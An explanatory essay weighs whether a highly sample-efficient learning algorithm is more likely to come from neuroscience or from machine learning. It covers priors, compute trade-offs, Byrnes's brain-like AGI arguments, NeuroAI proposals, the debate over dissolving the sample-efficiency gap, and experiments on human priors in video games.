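# Whether a highly sample-efficient learning algorithm would come from neuroscience or from machine learning

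## What sample efficiency means and what it means for an algorithm to come from a field

Sample efficiency measures how little data, or interaction with the world, a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. A program that plays decent chess after a thousand games is more sample-efficient than one that needs a million. The game-playing AI systems of the 2010s needed many orders of magnitude more practice than human experts to become expert at chess or Atari video games. Later systems need much less practice, but people still learn many skills from far less data than AI systems use.

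Some researchers expect a better learning algorithm to close the gap, but they disagree about who will find it. It might be neuroscientists, since the brain presumably runs such an algorithm already, or it might be people in machine learning, the engineering field that builds systems that improve with experience. The answer matters to anyone who fears that such an algorithm would make AI powerful before anybody knows how to make it safe. They have a reason to want to delay it, and one conceivable way is to withhold funding from certain kinds of brain research. Whether that would work depends on where the algorithm would come from, and people use "come from" to mean several different things.

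### The learning algorithm, the trained system and the prior

A learning algorithm is the procedure that changes a system in response to experience, and the trained system is the result. For example, a neural network is a program in which many simple units pass signals to each other through connections of adjustable strength, called weights. Its learning algorithm is a fairly short set of instructions for slightly adjusting the weights after each batch of examples. The trained system is the millions or billions of weights that result. Many students can write the learning algorithm, but nobody can explain, weight by weight, how the trained network recognises a fish.

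An adult brain is a trained system too. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised January 2026), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works from the neuroscience literature, argues for the hypothesis that more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, starts life producing signals of no use to the animal and becomes useful only by learning. He expects most evolutionary psychologists to reject it. If he is right, finding the brain's learning algorithm is a far smaller job than explaining what an adult knows.

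In Byrnes's sense of learning from scratch, the genes still supply the rules for changing connections, the large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each region learns. Also, not every lasting change in a brain is part of a learning algorithm of the relevant kind. Byrnes describes a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes the animal more aggressive the more fights it has won, which is closer to keeping a count than to the kind of learning needed for chess.

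The prior is what a learner assumes about the world before it meets the data. It can come from evolution, a designer or earlier learning. The networks that engineers long favoured for recognising images have a built-in assumption that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in the picture, so they don't have to learn to recognise a cat separately in each part of it. A child of eight who learns a card game in ten minutes already knows about taking turns, winning and cheating, and even a three-month-old baby, by Byrnes's count, has had about four million waking seconds of experience. So when a person learns something from five examples, researchers dispute how much is due to the learning algorithm and how much to the prior.

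### Sample efficiency and compute efficiency

Compute efficiency is how little computation a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. It is easy to run this together with sample efficiency, because a good learner sounds like one that is economical with everything. Here are two invented learners that reach the same score at the same game. After each game a learner runs some number of updates, each of which adjusts its weights once, at a cost of a billion arithmetic operations. (The example ignores the cost of playing the games.)

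| | Games needed | Updates per game | Total updates | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10 trillion |
| Learner B | 1,000 | 50 | 50,000 | 50 trillion |

Learner B is more sample-efficient because it needs a tenth as many games as Learner A, while A is more compute-efficient because it needs a fifth as many operations. A is the better choice if the games run in a simulator that takes little compute, but B is better if each game puts an hour of wear on a robot arm.

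Real systems behave much like this. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) studied networks that learn to estimate how much reward each action will bring, and varied the number of updates per unit of data (σ). As σ rises, the data needed to reach a target score steadily falls, but along most of the curve the computation needed rises. The largest σ that a fixed computing budget allows therefore minimizes the data needed.

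The trade has limits. The computation needed follows a sum of two power laws in σ, and in many of the test environments, lowering σ below a certain value stopped saving computation. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) found that a larger network and a higher σ each improve data efficiency, and that raising only one takes substantially more data than dividing the computation well between them.

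So a laboratory can gain some sample efficiency by using more computing power, without inventing anything. The people in this debate mean an algorithm that needs much less data for any given amount of computation.

People also distinguish sample efficiency from computing needs when they argue about the brain. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, believes that the brain is much more sample-efficient than existing deep networks. The commenter also expects superintelligence to need relatively little computing power, but bases this mainly on guesses about how much computation the brain does and less on its sample efficiency. The commenter estimates that more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual, so a person has received either very little data or an enormous amount, depending on whether visual data is counted.

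### The kinds of learning in dispute

Pretraining is a long first stage of learning on broad data, before a system is applied to a particular task. A large language model, such as those behind today's chatbots, pretrains by predicting the next fragment of text across an enormous amount of writing. What it learns becomes its prior for later tasks. This is why a pretrained model can often learn a new task from a handful of examples, though it has already trained on more text than a person could read in many lifetimes. Its sample efficiency looks very high if one counts only the examples from the new task, but very low if one includes the pretraining data.

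Reinforcement learning means using a reward signal to learn which actions to take. In a made-up example from Byrnes, a bird's brainstem can score how good a song sounds but has no instructions for singing one. The bird sings, the brainstem scores the result, and the song improves by trial and error. The scoring circuit is the reward function, the rule that computes the reward. The procedure that uses the scores to improve the singing is the learning algorithm. The same procedure with a different reward function would produce a different song.

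Reinforcement learning can be model-free or model-based. A model-free courier in a strange city would learn, corner by corner, which turn has tended to lead to a quick delivery. A model-based courier would learn how the streets connect and use that to predict where each turn leads. When a bridge closes, the model-free courier has to relearn many corners by getting stuck, while the model-based courier can work out a detour before setting off. The learned predictor is called a world model. A system can plan with it and also practise inside it, trying out actions on predicted streets instead of real ones. This can reduce the real experience the system needs, but it takes extra computation and leads to mistakes wherever the predictions are wrong. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Byrnes describes the human brain as running a "yet-to-be-invented variation" on model-based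 reinforcement learning, so these methods are relevant to both neuroscience and machine learning.

Continual learning means learning during use without erasing what the system learned before. People do this all day, but developers of language models mostly train a model, freeze its weights and then release it. Continuing to train the model during use is hard because learning a new task tends to overwrite the weights that an old task relied on. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017), a review from the AI laboratory DeepMind, describes one early remedy, called elastic weight consolidation. It pulls each weight toward its old value, and the pull is stronger the more the old task depends on that weight.

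Credit assignment underlies all of these. It is the problem of working out which internal connections to change, and how, to improve a result. After a chess loss, for example, the player's brain would have to find which of a vast number of connections made the bad move likely. Engineers mostly use backpropagation, which measures the error at the network's output and then works backwards, layer by layer, to calculate how a small change in each weight would have affected it. Byrnes reports wide agreement that biological neurons cannot run backpropagation as such. The backward calculation needs the strengths of the forward connections, and neurons have no known way of sending that information back. Researchers have proposed many substitutes that neurons might run. If the brain solves credit assignment across many layers by a better method than backpropagation, that method is about the most valuable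 thing a neuroscientist could give an engineer.

### Four senses of "come from neuroscience"

An algorithm comes from neuroscience in the most literal sense when neuroscientists measure a learning rule in the brain and engineers copy it into code. This is *copying*, and it requires that the measurement come first and capture the details that make the rule work. Hassabis and colleagues describe something close to this. If neuroscientists found a new facet of biological computation that was critical to some mental function, they argue, AI researchers should consider it an excellent candidate for building into AI systems. But they distance themselves from projects that try to reproduce neural circuits closely, since they want the general procedure and don't need the biological details.

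In *inspiration*, engineers take an idea from brain science, leave out most of the biology, and do the rest themselves. The link can be very loose. According to The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence*, John von Neumann's 49-page report of 1945 on the design of the digital computer cited only one work, a founding paper of computational neuroscience. Few people would credit neuroscience with inventing the computer on that basis. Experience replay, in which a game-playing network stores some of its past experiences and learns from them again later, has a closer link. Hassabis and colleagues trace it to theories of how the hippocampus and the neocortex divide the work of memory. The engineers took a plan for reusing data from those theories, but no measured rule for changing a synapse.

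Under *confirmation*, engineers invent an algorithm and brain evidence later supports it. The standard case is temporal-difference learning, in which a system corrects each prediction of future reward using the prediction it makes a moment later, without waiting for the final outcome. *Reinforcement learning in artificial and biological systems* (Neftci and Averbeck, 2019) describes it as a method developed for artificial agents that later became a foundational framework for interpreting dopamine neurons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (Botvinick, Wang and colleagues, 2020) also offers neuroscientists a newer set of engineering methods as a source of ideas about the brain. *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (Gershman, 2024) concludes more broadly that AI researchers took only loose inspiration from the brain, and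 that ideas passed mostly from AI to neuroscience.

The remaining case is *independent invention*. A team improving a planner for warehouse robots might build a system that learns from a few examples, as people do, without having consulted brain research and without anyone having shown that the brain works the same way. Neuroscience would have played no part in the resemblance. People sometimes call both this and confirmation "convergence", because in both cases engineers and evolution arrived at similar algorithms separately. An algorithm can also succeed without resembling the brain. The Transmitter calls transformers, the network design behind large language models, notable both for their power and for how unlike the brain they are.

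### Where psychology falls

Whether temporal-difference learning has roots in neuroscience depends on what counts as neuroscience. Neftci and Averbeck recount that early work on reinforcement learning drew on learning rules from Bush and Mosteller and from Rescorla and Wagner. In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, an animal changes its expectation in proportion to the difference between the reward it got and the reward it expected. These rules came from experiments on what animals did after a bell or a light, and developing them did not require recording from neurons.

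Hassabis and colleagues would credit this to neuroscience, because they define the term to include every field that studies the brain or the behaviour it generates, including psychology. Someone who reserves the term for the study of brain tissue would credit psychology instead. Whether neuroscience helped to found reinforcement learning or first contributed later, with the dopamine evidence, therefore depends on the definition.

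The wide definition has some justification. Hassabis and colleagues want to know what problem the brain solves and by what procedure, and they care much less about the physical machinery. Behavioural experiments can reveal a lot about both the problem and the procedure. But the narrow definition is more useful for thinking about research funding, because a funder can stop paying for brain maps without stopping psychologists from testing how toddlers learn words.

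### Why "brain-like" does not settle the matter

Much of the argument about these questions uses Byrnes's term "brain-like AGI". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can figure things out and get things done across the whole range of what people do. Brain-like AGI works by principles of learning and cognition similar to the human brain's. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes explains that he means "copying (or reinventing)" the brain's high-level algorithms, and that low-level details such as spiking neurons are irrelevant.

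Because of the words in parentheses, Byrnes's definition applies no matter which field finds the algorithm. Suppose that one laboratory reads a learning rule off a detailed map of mouse cortex and programs it. Another laboratory, which employs no neuroscientists, spends the same years fixing the faults of its world models and ends up with the same program, line for line. Both programs count as brain-like AGI under the definition. They should, since Byrnes's main concern is how to keep such a system safe, and the safety problems do not depend on who wrote the code. But "brain-like" describes the finished algorithm, while "from neuroscience" describes its history, so someone could be certain that the algorithm will be brain-like and still expect machine learning to find it. Consistent with this, Byrnes's post on learning from scratch wishes that everyone in the world, without an exception for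 engineers, would stop working out the details of the brain's learning algorithms until safety research has made much more progress.

A funder who can influence only neuroscience can do less. If engineers would get the algorithm by copying the brain, withholding money from brain mapping and from recordings of changing synapses would directly hinder them, because they cannot copy what nobody has measured. If they would draw only inspiration from neuroscience, withholding money could delay only the hints that nobody has found yet, since decades of brain research are already published. If brain evidence would only confirm an algorithm that engineers already had, its absence might slow them a little, since Hassabis and colleagues value such evidence as a sign of which half-working methods deserve more effort, but they would still have the method. A change in the neuroscience budget would have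 almost no effect on a laboratory that invents the algorithm independently.

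## Four answers and the arguments for them

Researchers who expect a much more sample-efficient algorithm disagree about its source. Some expect it to come from neuroscience, some expect it to come from machine learning, and some think both fields are converging on the same design. Others doubt that there is any one algorithm to find. Few people hold just one of these views, and some of the arguments support a view other than their author's.

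### Neuroscience will supply it

The best-known case for neuroscience is *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022), which called for large-scale investment in "NeuroAI", research that combines neuroscience with AI. *Nature Communications* published a version the next year. Many of the 27 signatories would stand to gain from such investment, but they include Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who made their names in machine learning, so it would be unfair to read the paper as neuroscientists defending their budgets.

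Their case begins with what animals can do and AI can't. A chess program can beat any human, they point out, but no machine could walk to the shelf, take down the chess set, lay out the pieces and play, or build a nest or care for young. They rank AI's sensorimotor abilities (perceiving and moving in a physical world) below those of a four-year-old, and even below those of simple animals. Brains prove that a physical system can have these abilities, so someone who studied brains closely enough should be able to find out how.

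Zador and colleagues argue that research on mice can help explain general intelligence. They cite the roboticist Hans Moravec, who believed that abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old and worked only because much older perceptual and motor skills supported it. In their view, the important ingredients, such as adaptability and the ability to generalize from sparse observations, already exist in some form in circuits that have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years. If so, neuroscientists can look for them in rats and mice, using experiments that nobody would allow on people.

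Zador and colleagues then argue that animals are flexible because evolution and development give them most of the skills they need, or let them pick those skills up quickly. Machine-learning researchers have tried several alternatives to training from scratch, including continual learning and learning from a single example, but as of 2022 Zador and colleagues thought that none came close to the flexibility of most animals. They proposed studying the circuits that evolution has already optimized.

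This is a weaker argument for a new learning algorithm than it looks, because innate circuits are part of the prior. If a foal can walk within hours because of its wiring at birth, an engineer could copy that wiring to give a walking robot a better starting point without changing the learning algorithm. The argument also fits badly with Byrnes's hypothesis that most of the human brain learns from scratch.

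Another of their arguments does concern learning. In a recurrent network, signals loop back, so what the network did a moment ago affects what it does next. Credit assignment therefore has to reach back over many steps, which engineers have no efficient way to do. The brain is full of loops, yet it apparently assigns credit very well, even better than the methods engineers use on networks without loops. If neuroscientists worked out how the brain does this, engineers could copy the rule.

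Zador and colleagues also point to energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, while training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took more than 1,000 megawatt-hours. A brain would need about 5,700 years to use that much. But a learner can use little energy and still need a lot of data. The brain saves energy partly because its neurons are silent most of the time, which has no obvious bearing on how many examples it needs.

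They proposed measuring progress with an "embodied Turing test". In Alan Turing's original test, a judge tries to tell a machine's conversation from a person's. In the embodied version, an artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. Researchers would begin with simple animals such as worms and flies, then move on to fish, rodents and finally primates, doing much of the work in simulation. The signatories admit that it will be very hard to decide which details of the brain's circuitry, biophysics and chemistry engineers can ignore.

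The paper came out just before ChatGPT, and its remarks about how poorly language models reason no longer describe the leading systems. Its argument from physical skill does not depend on those remarks.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and was first author of the 2017 review, no longer clearly favors neuroscience. The review listed efficient learning, transfer between tasks, and imagination and planning among the abilities that AI still lacked, and recommended the brain as a source of ideas. In interviews in 2025 and early 2026, he named continual learning, long-term planning and better memory as missing, and thought that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs. His list has barely changed, but it doesn't show which field will supply the missing abilities, and his own company works on them mostly by building and training models.

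The largest recent bet on neuroscience is Flourish, a company that neuroscientist Thomas Reardon and former Amazon executive Rob Williams founded in 2025. It has raised $500 million at a $2.5 billion valuation, according to *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (Deutscher, 2026), which relays reporting by Wired. The company plans to have its own neuroscience laboratory with electron microscopes and to focus partly on cortical columns, structures of neurons that many researchers believe play a key role in processing information. Because Flourish plans to measure the brain before it builds, its approach is closer to copying the brain than that of most brain-inspired ventures. It reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years.

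Flourish's main aim, though, is to use less power, and Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) also described its purpose as energy-efficient AI. The link to sample efficiency is looser. The company wants to put a model that learns continuously on consumer devices, where it would have only one user's data to learn from. The investment is modest evidence because it shows only that some investors think the odds are worth a bet, and Reardon is a venture partner at Lux Capital, one of the major investors.

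### Machine learning will supply it

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, described a pattern that recurred over seventy years of AI research. Researchers built their own understanding of a problem into a system, which helped for a while, but then others overtook them with a more general method and much more computing power. The winning method was massive search in chess, and search combined with learning from self-play in Go. Speech recognition and computer vision followed the same pattern. Sutton concluded that designers should build in only general methods that let a system discover things for itself.

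People often cite Sutton's essay against brain-inspired AI, and it counts against part of what Zador and colleagues want, because copying the innate circuits of a fly or a mouse would mean building in evolution's discoveries. But Sutton thinks designers should build in a general learning rule, and his argument would be the same if that rule came from a brain.

The bitter lesson is also about computing power much more than data. The winning game-playing systems relied partly on enormous amounts of practice, which computers could easily generate. The repeated success of methods that use a lot of data is weak evidence that machine learning will find one that needs very little.

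In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton criticised large language models for learning to imitate text instead of learning from the results of their own actions. The same year he presented OaK, a design for a model-based reinforcement learner in which every component keeps learning during use. This is close to what Byrnes thinks the brain does, though Sutton developed it without relying on detailed measurements of the brain. But he also told Patel that understanding a squirrel would take researchers most of the way to understanding human intelligence, a view consistent with the NeuroAI white paper.

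The problem an algorithm has to solve may also shape it more than biology does. For example, an animal may get food, or a program points, long after the action that earned them. Only some methods can handle such delayed rewards, and an engineer can find them by thinking about the problem and testing candidates. Knowing that neurons are slow and noisy narrows the choice much less. If so, this would help explain why, as Gershman concluded, ideas mostly passed from AI to neuroscience. But it also supports convergence, because if only a few methods solve the problem well, evolution should have found one of them.

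The Transmitter predicts that the two fields will keep diverging. A decade ago recurrent networks, with their brain-like loops, seemed the most promising approach to speech and language, but transformers replaced them. A transformer has no such loops and doesn't track the passage of time, but instead labels each word with its position in the text. One of its central operations multiplies one set of activity levels by another, which would be awkward to do with neurons but is easy on a digital computer. So engineers can try many algorithms that were never available to evolution, and the best one may be among them.

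Engineers can also experiment cheaply and quickly. A researcher with an idea for a learning rule can write the code in the morning, train a small network overnight and drop the idea the next day. A neuroscientist who wants to know whether mice use the rule may spend months preparing animals and recording from them, and may still measure only a tiny fraction of the relevant connections. Thousands of engineers can run such tests at once, and anyone can reuse a result as soon as its code is public. It's hard to see how neuroscience could match that pace. Still, decades of this fast search have not produced a learner that picks up new skills as people do, so its defenders need a reason to think it is now close to producing one.

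### Both fields will converge on a brain-like design

Byrnes (2025) expects AGI to work much as the brain does, whether engineers copy the brain's method or reinvent it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has yet discovered and that large language models lack. His main evidence is the human cortex. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers, and he thinks the whole cortex runs a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. People invented farming, science and rocket ships with this one brain design. Nobody knows how the cortex works, and researchers have published dozens of conflicting theories of what its layers do.

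Byrnes gives three arguments for expecting the core to be simple, and he regards the one about the genome as the weakest. The genome is rather small, and it has to hold the instructions for building the algorithm along with those for the rest of the body.

He puts more weight on what people can learn. People can understand rocket engines, but their ancestors never encountered anything like them, so evolution can't have given the brain assumptions specific to them. The learning algorithm must rely on assumptions broad enough to cover rockets as well as plants and animal tracks. His examples are that patterns tend to recur and to be localized in time and space, and that things are often composed of other things. He doesn't see how an algorithm that assumes so little could be impossibly intricate.

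He is even more persuaded by the evidence that the cortex is built in much the same way all over, though it handles tasks as different as vision and language.

The rocket argument is convincing against the idea that the brain has special machinery for each subject, but less convincing against complexity in general. A method can assume little about the world and still need many parts to keep its learning stable or to select what to remember. A reader made a related objection to Byrnes, saying that the information in a genome need not resemble a short, elegant program and that the machinery of cells and the womb may supply pieces of the algorithm as the brain grows. Byrnes answered that the genome specifies that machinery too. He also excludes much of the brain from his claim, because nobody needs to reverse-engineer parts such as the instructions for which muscles to contract when vomiting.

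Even a simple core would not guarantee convergence, because several simple algorithms may learn well, and engineers may find one that evolution missed. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Byrnes in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, doesn't put most of his probability on brain-like AGI, even assuming that AGI turns out very different from a language model. To argue for convergence, Byrnes must also assume either that problems have few good methods of solution or that engineers will take hints from the brain.

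Byrnes does expect hints from neuroscience, but late in the process. He thinks the path to AGI depends on researchers who play with toy models and publish their papers and code, which is mostly machine-learning work. Once they understand in broad outline how the brain figures things out, he expects that they can look up its remaining tricks whenever they get stuck, using a "neuroscience overhang" of 100,000 papers that have already been published.

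One objection is that if the algorithm were simple and worth a fortune, somebody would probably have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that such late discoveries are rare, but he mentions wheels on suitcases, which people could have invented much earlier, and the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics whose proof might be elegant in hindsight despite the long search.

His forecasts go well beyond the argument for a simple core. He guesses that human-level AGI running at human speed will need something like one gaming graphics card, even to train from scratch. He thinks perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research will separate the first impressive results from superintelligence (AI far better than people in essentially every domain). He expects AGI in "probably 5–25 years", and told a reader "probably within 25 years", though without overwhelming confidence. He bases the hardware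 estimate mainly on his opinions about what computations the brain does, so someone could accept the rocket argument and still reject that estimate.

Greenblatt does roughly that. He says much of a modern language model also has a simple core, which you could explain in a 30-page guide, but it still took many years of research to get from there to today's systems. He expects weaker versions of any new method to come first, perhaps in combination with language models. He thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will use a far bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

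Another commenter supported him by arguing that evolution works in small steps, so the brain's algorithm should consist of many innovations that were each useful alone. Somebody else replied that engineers might not discover them in the order they evolved. Similarly, a person who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in.

Flapping Airplanes, a start-up that raised a $180 million seed round in January 2026, works between the two fields and wants to train models with far less data. Its founders explain the name by comparing today's AI systems to airliners and brains to birds. They want to build something less like an airliner, though not a bird. They see the brain as a source of ideas and as proof that much better learning is possible, but they don't plan to reproduce its circuits. This is inspiration in the sense of the previous section.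 The company's success would support Byrnes only if its algorithm turned out to work roughly as the brain's does.

### There is no single algorithm to find

The 2026 LessWrong essay on dissolving the sample-efficiency gap makes the fullest case that several familiar causes explain most of the human advantage. It starts with unfair comparisons, such as saying that a teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours without counting nearly two decades of seeing, moving about and predicting what others will do. That experience gives the teenager a rich prior, while the network in the comparison often starts from random weights.

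The essay then argues that language models learn inefficiently partly because developers of the leading models have had little reason to use more efficient methods that already exist. Text has been plentiful, so training on more of it has usually made more sense than trying to learn more from each page. Training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training on an equal amount of new text. Developers have also concentrated their reinforcement learning on areas such as mathematics and code, where a program can easily check the answer and there is less need for a learned world model.

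Size matters as well. The brain has something like 150 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, which may be fifteen times the number of weights in one of the largest language models, if rumours about its size are right. A larger network generally needs less data to reach a given level of performance. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula to this trade in language models:

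L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the error in the model's predictions, N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. A larger N shrinks the middle term, so the final term can be larger, and D smaller, for the same total error. The essay suggests that evolution pushed this tradeoff to an extreme, because an animal can grow a bigger brain but has only one lifetime of data.

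But the formula also limits how much size can explain, since even an infinitely large network removes only the middle term. If both exponents are about 0.35, near the published estimates, and the original network divided its computation optimally between size and data, infinite size would cut the data needed by a factor of only about seven. A language model trains on roughly ten thousand times as many words as a child hears, so if anything like this formula applies to brains, something other than size must explain most of the difference. The essay does attribute it to several causes.

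The essay argues that the brain is unlikely to provide a better learning rule. Researchers have designed many substitutes for backpropagation to suit neurons, which have to work with local and noisy signals. Graphics chips don't have this constraint, and on current evidence none of the substitutes matches backpropagation on large-scale machine-learning tasks. This is evidence against the hope that Zador and colleagues place in the brain's method of credit assignment, but it is weak evidence if the brain uses none of these substitutes. The essay presents innate reward functions as a more plausible explanation, one the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone favours.

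The essay concludes that the remaining work is mostly improving and combining components that engineers know at least in outline, including world models, replay, synthetic data and continual learning. Most of these reduce the data needed by using more computation. The essay mentions an exception, in which pretraining on artificial patterns from simple grid simulations reduced both, but predicts that engineers will use up such easy gains. It therefore argues that training an AGI will probably take more than a thousand times the computation that the best consumer graphics card can provide.

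Byrnes replied that his case does not depend on the teenager's thirty hours. He is sure that no general-purpose learning algorithm that exists today would drive like a person after the equivalent of eighteen years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, followed by thirty hours in a real car. If one could, he argued, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what the self-driving companies did.

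The essayist agreed that a few algorithmic ideas are missing, especially for training world models that generalize to new situations. But the essayist saw about a 60% chance that a vastly larger version of an existing model-based learner, perhaps with a few ordinary additions, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied real driving. Such a model would not fit on a car's computer, which may be one reason nobody has built it. So they agree that today's leading language models lack model-based reinforcement learning, but disagree about whether the finished version will need far more computation or far less.

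Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, asks how much of a new paradigm AGI would need, which is more useful than asking whether it would need one. His landmarks in the development of modern language models run from neural networks in the 1950s through the transformer in 2017 to chain of thought (reasoning step by step before answering) in 2024. Engineers added chain of thought to existing models. The essayist is right to call the missing idea a component if it is an addition of that size, but Byrnes's description of an undiscovered core is more accurate if the idea is as basic as the neural network itself.

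### Where the answers part

Which answer is right depends largely on how much of the human advantage in sample efficiency is algorithmic. If people need little data mainly because of their priors and the size of their brains, neither field has a great discovery to make, and the essay is broadly right. Byrnes is right only if priors and brain size leave a large part of the advantage unexplained. Zador and colleagues could continue their research programme either way, but if most of the advantage comes from priors that evolved, neuroscientists would give engineers innate circuits rather than a learning algorithm.

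The parties also disagree about the history. Zador and colleagues say neuroscience drove progress in vision and in learning from reward, while Gershman examined claims of this sort and found only loose inspiration. Even if they agreed about the past, they could disagree about what it implies. The founders of neural networks had slow computers and very little data about the brain. Engineers now have fast computers and neuroscientists have far more data, and it isn't obvious which change matters more.

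The case that engineers will find such an algorithm without neuroscience depends partly on how far machine learning has come. If today's world models and continual-learning methods already approach human efficiency on hard and varied tasks, closing the remaining gap may take only ordinary engineering. If they do so only in games, or only with a new design for each task, Byrnes has a better case that something basic is missing.

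They also disagree about what studying a brain could reveal. Flourish is betting that close study of cortical columns will show engineers how to build better models. The Transmitter doubts the value of wiring diagrams, because the engineers at OpenAI know every connection and weight in ChatGPT and still don't deeply understand how the trained model works. But those engineers do understand its learning algorithm, because they wrote it. A neuroscientist with a complete map of a brain would have to work backwards from the wiring to the learning algorithm, which may be possible only if the algorithm leaves traces in the wiring.

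## How much of the human advantage is due to the learning algorithm

### The raw ratios

By the age of twelve, a child has heard about 100 million words. This is a high estimate, since recordings of small children suggest they hear only a few million words a year from adults. Meta trained Llama 3.1, an open language model from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, and some later open models were trained on up to 40 trillion. A token is a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, so these training sets contain roughly 11 to 30 trillion words. People often say that a model is trained on ten thousand times as many words as a child hears, which fits the training sets of 2022 but is at least ten times too low for these.

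Another comparison comes from the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached Grandmaster league in 2019, first learned to imitate 971,000 human games, or about 18 years of play. It then practised against versions of itself. DeepMind's paper gives no total for this stage, but its details allow an estimate. Twelve learners each took in about 25,000 new steps per second for 44 days, and a step covered about 0.37 seconds of game time on average. That comes to about 13,300 years of play, or 1,100 years per learner. A person can become competitive in well under a year.

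A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, and 30 hours at an average of 30 miles an hour is 900 miles. Waymo's driverless cars have driven about 200 million miles on public roads, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion with its supervised self-driving software.

| Skill | Person | Machine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 100 million words | 11–30 trillion words | 110,000–300,000 |
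| StarCraft II | under 1 year | 13,300 years | over 13,000 |
| Driving (Waymo) | 900 miles | 200 million miles | about 220,000 |
| Driving (Tesla) | 900 miles | 10 billion miles | about 11 million |

No row of this table measures sample efficiency, because none compares learners that reached the same performance. A large language model can discuss contract law in a dozen languages, which no twelve-year-old can. A teenager with 30 hours of practice is a poor driver, whereas Waymo has to satisfy regulators that its cars are safe with nobody at the wheel. Mileage is also a bad measure of training data, because not every mile driven is necessarily used for training, and both companies also train heavily in simulation. The ratios are therefore too high even before correcting for people's prior knowledge, what they see, and their brains.

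### What people know before they start

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much prior knowledge helps players by changing a game so that they could use less of it. In the original game, a robot climbs ladders and avoids hazards to reach a princess. Forty people, given no instructions, finished it in just under a minute on average, using about 3,000 key presses. Another forty played the same game with meaningless textures in place of the familiar pictures, and needed about two minutes and 6,500 presses. A reinforcement-learning agent with a built-in reward for curiosity took about 4 million actions on either version. The textures didn't slow the agent because it had no prior knowledge of objects such as ladders.

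Hiding the meaning of the pictures therefore cut the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. To see which kinds of knowledge mattered most, the researchers built a larger game with a key and a door, and recruited 120 people for each version.

| What the players saw | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Original game | 1.8 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 |
| Misleading pictures (enemies drawn as coins, for example) | 6.1 |
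| Decoy blocks everywhere, hiding where the objects are | 7.7 |
| Textures hiding where one can walk or climb | 4.7 |
| The same, with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 |
| All of these cues hidden | 20 |

Players benefited from knowing that keys open doors, but they benefited more from assuming that anything that stands out is worth a visit and that things that look alike behave alike. When all the cues were hidden, players wandered almost at random and died 40 times on average, up from 3.3. Many said they could finish only by memorising the level. So many gave up that the researchers more than doubled the pay. The average probably understates the slowdown, since it leaves out the players who quit.

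The larger game gives no direct ratio between people and machines, because the agents of 2018 could not solve it. If the same elevenfold slowdown applied to the smaller game, people would need about 33,000 key presses against the agent's 4 million, a gap of about 120 times. Accounting for all of the players' priors would shrink this gap further, because they still knew that things fall, that arrow keys move a character and that games have goals. Machines have also improved, and later model-based agents have learned many Atari games from about two hours of play.

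Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, did the reverse and gave a machine some of the knowledge that people bring. Their agent, EMPA, gets a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels. It takes for granted that a game consists of kinds of objects, that some of them pursue goals, and that things happen when objects touch. Each guess at the rules, θ, is a short program, and EMPA scores it by Bayes' rule:

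P(θ | what happened) ∝ P(what happened | θ) × P(θ)

It then plans to bring together kinds of objects it has not yet seen touch, because those contacts are the most informative. It simulates the results of its actions using its best guess at the rules.

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games. They scored each player's efficiency by multiplying the share of levels completed by the number of levels completed per step. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's, above or below, on 79 games. Double DQN, a model-free network, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game modelled on *Zelda*, people and EMPA could win every level within 500 steps, while Double DQN took 100,000 steps to win four levels and never won the fifth.

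Strong assumptions help so much because they limit the number of candidates a learner has to consider. With ten kinds of object, EMPA's language can describe more than 3.6 × 10^37 different games. Identifying the right one takes only about 125 bits, so in principle 125 well-chosen yes-or-no observations could be enough. A few hundred steps of play can supply that much information. A network with random weights starts with far more candidates.

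However, EMPA had help that no child gets. All 90 games were written in the same description language from which EMPA draws its guesses, so it could express the right rules from the start. It also didn't have to turn pixels into objects. Its success depended on how it explored as well as what it knew, since it failed badly on many games when the researchers kept its model of objects but made it explore at random. The experiment shows that the right priors, with a planner able to exploit them, can close nearly the whole gap in small games, but it can't show where people get their priors.

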